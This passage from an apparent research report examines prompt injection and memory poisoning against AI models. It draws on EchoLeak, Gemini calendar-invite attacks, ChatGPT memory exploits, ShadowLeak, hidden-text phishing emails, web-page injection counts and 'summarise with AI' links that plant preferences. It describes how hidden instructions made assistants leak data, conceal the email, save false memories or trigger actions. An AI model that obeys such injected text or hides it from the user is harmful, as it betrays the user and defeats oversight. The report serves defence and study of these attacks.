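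Zhang and colleagues got better results from a much simpler measure, adding a sentence to the user's request that asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. The share of fully successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8% with GPT-5.4, and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT-5.4 agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but it nearly always revealed that it had done so. The user then has to read the report and delete the false memory, and a background check may produce no report.

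OpenClaw objected to the way the researchers had set up its agent. According to the Russian news report *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* (Antipov, 2026), the company recommends using a separate agent, without access to memory, files or the command line, to read untrusted emails and pass only a summary to the main assistant. The researchers hadn't tested this arrangement. It should prevent text in an email from being saved to memory directly, but the summary could still include a false claim. If the main assistant saved the new account number from the summary, the note would be two steps removed from the email's author.

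### Keeping the source with the note

On the view that each passage should carry its own label, the assistant should store the source along with the note. It could record that the supplier's email of 3 March contained a request to send payments to a new account, and that the consultant hasn't confirmed it. The note would be just as informative, and its wording would show that it has no authority over payments. Zhang and colleagues recommend such provenance tags, along with audit logs and confirmation for sensitive notes. Antipov reports that OpenClaw is considering similar controls.

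None of the four studies tested provenance tags. The nearest evidence is a MemHarmBench experiment on a field that named the record a rule applied to. The experiment kept the malicious rule the same and changed only this field, which either matched the record in the later task or conflicted with it. With GPT-5 in Claude Code, a conflict lowered retention from 60% to 40% of 120 cases and adoption from 45% to 25%. The agent still adopted 62.5% of the rules it retained despite the conflict. In some runs it reconciled the mismatch and applied the rule anyway.

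The field came from the same untrusted file as the rule, so this doesn't show how a model would treat a label the harness assigned. It suggests, but doesn't prove, that information attached to a note affects how a model uses it, which agrees with the evidence on labels within a single session. A payment policy like CaMeL's could more strictly enforce limits based on a note's stored source.

The harness would have to attach the label when it writes the note, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the label from a paraphrase. It would also have to label the assistant's records of its own actions. Suppose the assistant once paid the supplier's new account by mistake. Its own record of the payment would be true, but it would look like good evidence that the account is the right one. A label on the original note wouldn't cover this record, and MemoryDojo's results on spreading suggest that such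 records are common.

Giving every new memory the lowest authority of anything that influenced the session would limit the authority of the payment record, but also that of a rule the consultant typed later in the same session. The harness can preserve the rule's authority by saving her words directly from her message and recording her as their author, rather than having the model summarise them.

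## What has been seen in deployed assistants

Researchers have produced similar failures in finished products, so the risk isn't confined to test harnesses. But neither a demonstration on the researchers' own accounts nor an injection found in an email or on a web page confirms that a user was harmed. That would require a real user who lost something because their assistant obeyed the injected text.

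### Demonstrations on real products

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, and named it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case in *EchoLeak*. An attacker could put an instruction in an email sent from outside the company. The employee didn't have to open the email, because Copilot could retrieve it from her mailbox when she asked a question about her work. Copilot could read every email and file that she could. It couldn't send email, but the researchers found a way to make its answer send confidential details to an outside server as soon as the answer appeared on her screen.

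Microsoft's injection classifier missed this one because the email was worded like an ordinary business request to a person. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and Microsoft and Aim published it in June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers, so EchoLeak counts as a demonstration. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores reflect how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, not how often attacks happen.

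Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone "weaponized" prompt injection to take data from a production system, though the attack was a controlled test. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, saw it as an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products.

Reddy and Gujral also mention reports that Microsoft added options to exclude outside emails from Copilot's context in some situations. That would protect the consultant from her supplier's email, but Copilot could no longer tell her what was new with the supplier.

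*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistants that placed instructions in the titles of calendar invitations, the subjects of emails, and shared documents. Anyone who knew a user's email address could send her an invitation. Unless she had restricted her calendar to known senders, the invitation would probably appear on it without her accepting. The instruction in the title took effect after she asked Gemini about her meetings.

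The effects depended on which services she had connected. In 14 scenarios, all on the researchers' own accounts, they included deleting calendar events, opening the windows of an apartment, turning on a boiler, streaming video of the user over Zoom and sending out the contents of emails. Google had given each service its own agent with a private context, and only the main model could start another agent. This separation did little to help because the calendar agent's output could contain any text, and it carried the instruction to the main model.

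Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. They scored likelihood by how much skill, equipment, time and access an attack requires, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people attempt these attacks. They did not themselves test the threat closest to standing context, a lasting change to Gemini's saved information, because another researcher had already demonstrated it.

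Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and asked for 90 days to respond. By June, it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injections. Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent the company videos of them working. Google has since been less dismissive of the general problem. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes for the company that engineers can't solve this problem once and move on.

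Both attacks used stored text that the assistant looked up. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown in 2024 that an attack could also persist in ChatGPT's memory. That May, he got ChatGPT to save false memories from outside content such as documents and web pages. OpenAI classed this as a safety issue, not a security flaw, and closed his report. In September, he published a stronger version, in which a saved memory made ChatGPT's Mac app send the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI had by then stopped the app from sending data out this way, but a web page or document could still cause ChatGPT to save a memory.

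OpenAI's fix limited what a false memory could do but did not settle whether ChatGPT should have trusted it. Much of Google's response was similar, since a confirmation step or a link filter works even when the model mistakes a third party's text for the user's. Both companies relied heavily on limits outside the model when they had to fix a live product quickly.

### Emails written for two readers

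Some phishing emails now target the user's AI assistant as well as the user. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. The sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain. It had a password-protected attachment that led to malware or a fake login, and hidden text that could make an assistant's summary of the inbox present the email as genuine or urgent.

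Barracuda also describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to include in its summary a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The email in the consultant's folder is very similar, except that her supplier's request is in plain view.

Mascellino doesn't report that any assistant obeyed or that anyone paid, and Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. Barracuda sells email security, so it has a commercial reason to publicise such emails. It also has access to a lot of email that independent researchers never see, so it's hard for them to check its findings or get similar evidence elsewhere.

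The emails aren't entirely new, since Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already described malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking messages. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this purpose. In October, five days after Barracuda's findings, *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) covered the subject for Malwarebytes, another security vendor. Several articles in a few months show that the industry is paying attention, but they can't be counted as separate campaigns.

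The hidden text is also weak evidence that such attacks work. Adding it to an email takes little effort, and the attachment can still fool the human reader if the assistant ignores the hidden text, so a criminal might include it without knowing whether it works.

### Web pages addressed to machines

The best counts of prompt injections come from the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of known attacks. After reviewing the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in every 124,000 addresses searched.

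Two other search services, which the researchers used to find more examples, raised the total to 15,387 injections. Few of them resemble the attacks that researchers demonstrate:

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether the reader is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
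| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than the total because one injection can have several aims. Only 13 were meant to extract information, including nine meant to extract the model's system prompt. Many of the others come from website owners who don't want machines to copy their pages. In the archive, 80.6% of injections were the site operator's own text, 17.6% were in material that others had placed on a platform, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts.

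Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by giving 13 models the pages that contained them, each in four formats, and asking for a summary. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of cases when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received its HTML code. The code often shows that a passage is invisible to human readers, while plain text does not. The comparison makes HTML look somewhat safer than it is, because 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in an error, mostly when a page was too long for the model.

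Programs that save web pages often keep only the text, so if the consultant clipped an article that way, a passage hidden from human readers could end up in her notes looking like any other paragraph. The passage might also have been on the page for a long time. About two thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

In six runs, a model warned that the page contained an injection and then followed it anyway. A user who sees such a warning can't assume that the rest of the answer is sound. The test covered only summaries, though, and doesn't show whether an assistant would have sent an email or made a payment.

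The researchers call their count a lower bound because it leaves out most pages behind a login and any site that shows an injection only to AI agents. The search phrases are a more serious limit, because they find only text that openly tells a model to drop its instructions. The line in the consultant's template contains no such phrase. In the WhisperBench experiments on memory, the models resisted blunt commands but were misled by claims that looked worth recording. The web count may therefore consist largely of the injections that good models are most likely to resist.

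Google searched later snapshots of the same archive for known phrases, then had Gemini classify the matches and people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and traps meant to waste an AI agent's time. It also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual website authors. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published.

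Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google didn't publish the number of cases, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Three months is also a short time to judge a trend. Google still expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated, because assistants are becoming more useful targets and attackers can automate more of their work.

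### Links that plant a preference

The evidence most relevant to persistent memory comes from ordinary businesses. Many websites now have a button for summarising the page with AI, which opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also include instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

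Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses, in industries including finance, health and legal services. Some may barely have considered it an attack, since free tools for making the buttons advertise them as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

This method is a problem for several of the views on authority because the company wrote the request, but it reaches the model as the user's message. Neither ranking text by role label nor letting only the user trigger a save would reliably stop it. But the application can tell that the text came from a link, so it could show her the part about memory and ask whether she wants it.

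Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the preference. It notes that the effects varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. Its article opens with a hypothetical finance chief who signs a multimillion-dollar contract after a planted recommendation. The later stories about a bankrupt business and a child's game are also hypothetical. Microsoft sells the security software for which the article supplies search queries.

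Even so, 31 companies in two months is good evidence that the practice exists outside laboratories. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that wrongly puts the number of companies at over 50, apparently by using the number of prompts instead. Incident counts based on such summaries would repeat the error.

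### When nobody is attacking

There is very little public evidence about cases like the consultant's meeting, where nobody was trying to manipulate the assistant. OpenAI described one in 2026, in which a code repository's instructions about posting conflicted with the user's and a long-running model followed the repository's.

The web studies also found other text that is neither hostile nor written by the user. Google found website authors who ask AI systems to add useful context to summaries of their pages. A reader might welcome the addition, or might want only the three sentences they asked for. Copyright notices addressed to AI systems also reflect a real interest of the author's, even if they conflict with the user's request.

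Cases without an attacker are also less likely to be recorded. If the consultant's assistant sent everyone the client list, she would probably complain that it had misunderstood her, and might never connect the mistake with one sentence in a transcript. Reynolds points out that in safety tests, a single failure label can cover a conflict between instructions, a faulty tool, an ambiguous policy or a lack of ability. Customer complaints are usually even vaguer. Anyone can learn whose instruction the assistant followed only if the company keeps the full context and someone reads it.

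### How much harm the record could miss

A successful attack can leave little evidence for the victim to find. EchoLeak's email instructed Copilot not to mention it. In the memory experiments, agents that had adopted an attacker's rule often still completed the user's task normally.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's deep research, a feature that Lockdown Mode now turns off. If the user had connected Gmail, an email containing hidden instructions could make deep research search the inbox and send what it found to an outside address. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. Because the data left from OpenAI's servers, the theft might not appear in the user's browser or her employer's monitoring, and only OpenAI would have been well placed to see it.

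If each successful attack had an independent one-in-twenty chance of being reported by a victim or company, there would still be about a 36% chance of no reports after 20 successful attacks (0.95<sup>20</sup>). That chance would fall below 5% only at around 59 attacks. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one. But an absence of known victims is much better evidence against thousands of successful attacks than against a few dozen.

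The number of attempts is also unknown, so nobody can calculate a success rate for deployed assistants. Barracuda gives no total for its emails, and Microsoft doesn't say how many links it examined. The two web studies count pages, but a page can do harm only if an assistant reads it, and neither study measured how often that happens.

Incentives distort the record in both directions. Security vendors gain customers from alarming reports, and researchers gain attention and sometimes bounties. The makers of assistants benefit from calling attacks theoretical and from finding no evidence of exploitation in logs that outsiders can't inspect. Demonstrations are the most trustworthy evidence, because the maker can repeat them and usually changes the product afterwards. But each one tested a product at one date, and the main ones here are from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show that current assistants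 would fail in the same way.

None of these sources identifies a user who lost money or data because an assistant obeyed text in a personal knowledge base (the user's stored notes, files and memories). The closest case is the planted preferences Microsoft describes, which companies aimed at real users' memories. But Microsoft's example of a preference being saved successfully uses a fictional website, and Microsoft doesn't name anyone who received bad advice because of a planted preference.

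Real harm may be rare so far, as well as hard to see. Google suggests that criminals avoided these attacks because they seemed difficult and because assistants often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. Ordinary phishing also still works, so a thief who wants to redirect a supplier's payment can write to the person who pays the bills. Criminals have less reason to rely on phishing as people let assistants handle invoices. A consultant whose assistant can read her supplier's emails and make payments is already a more attractive target than most of the users these reports describe.
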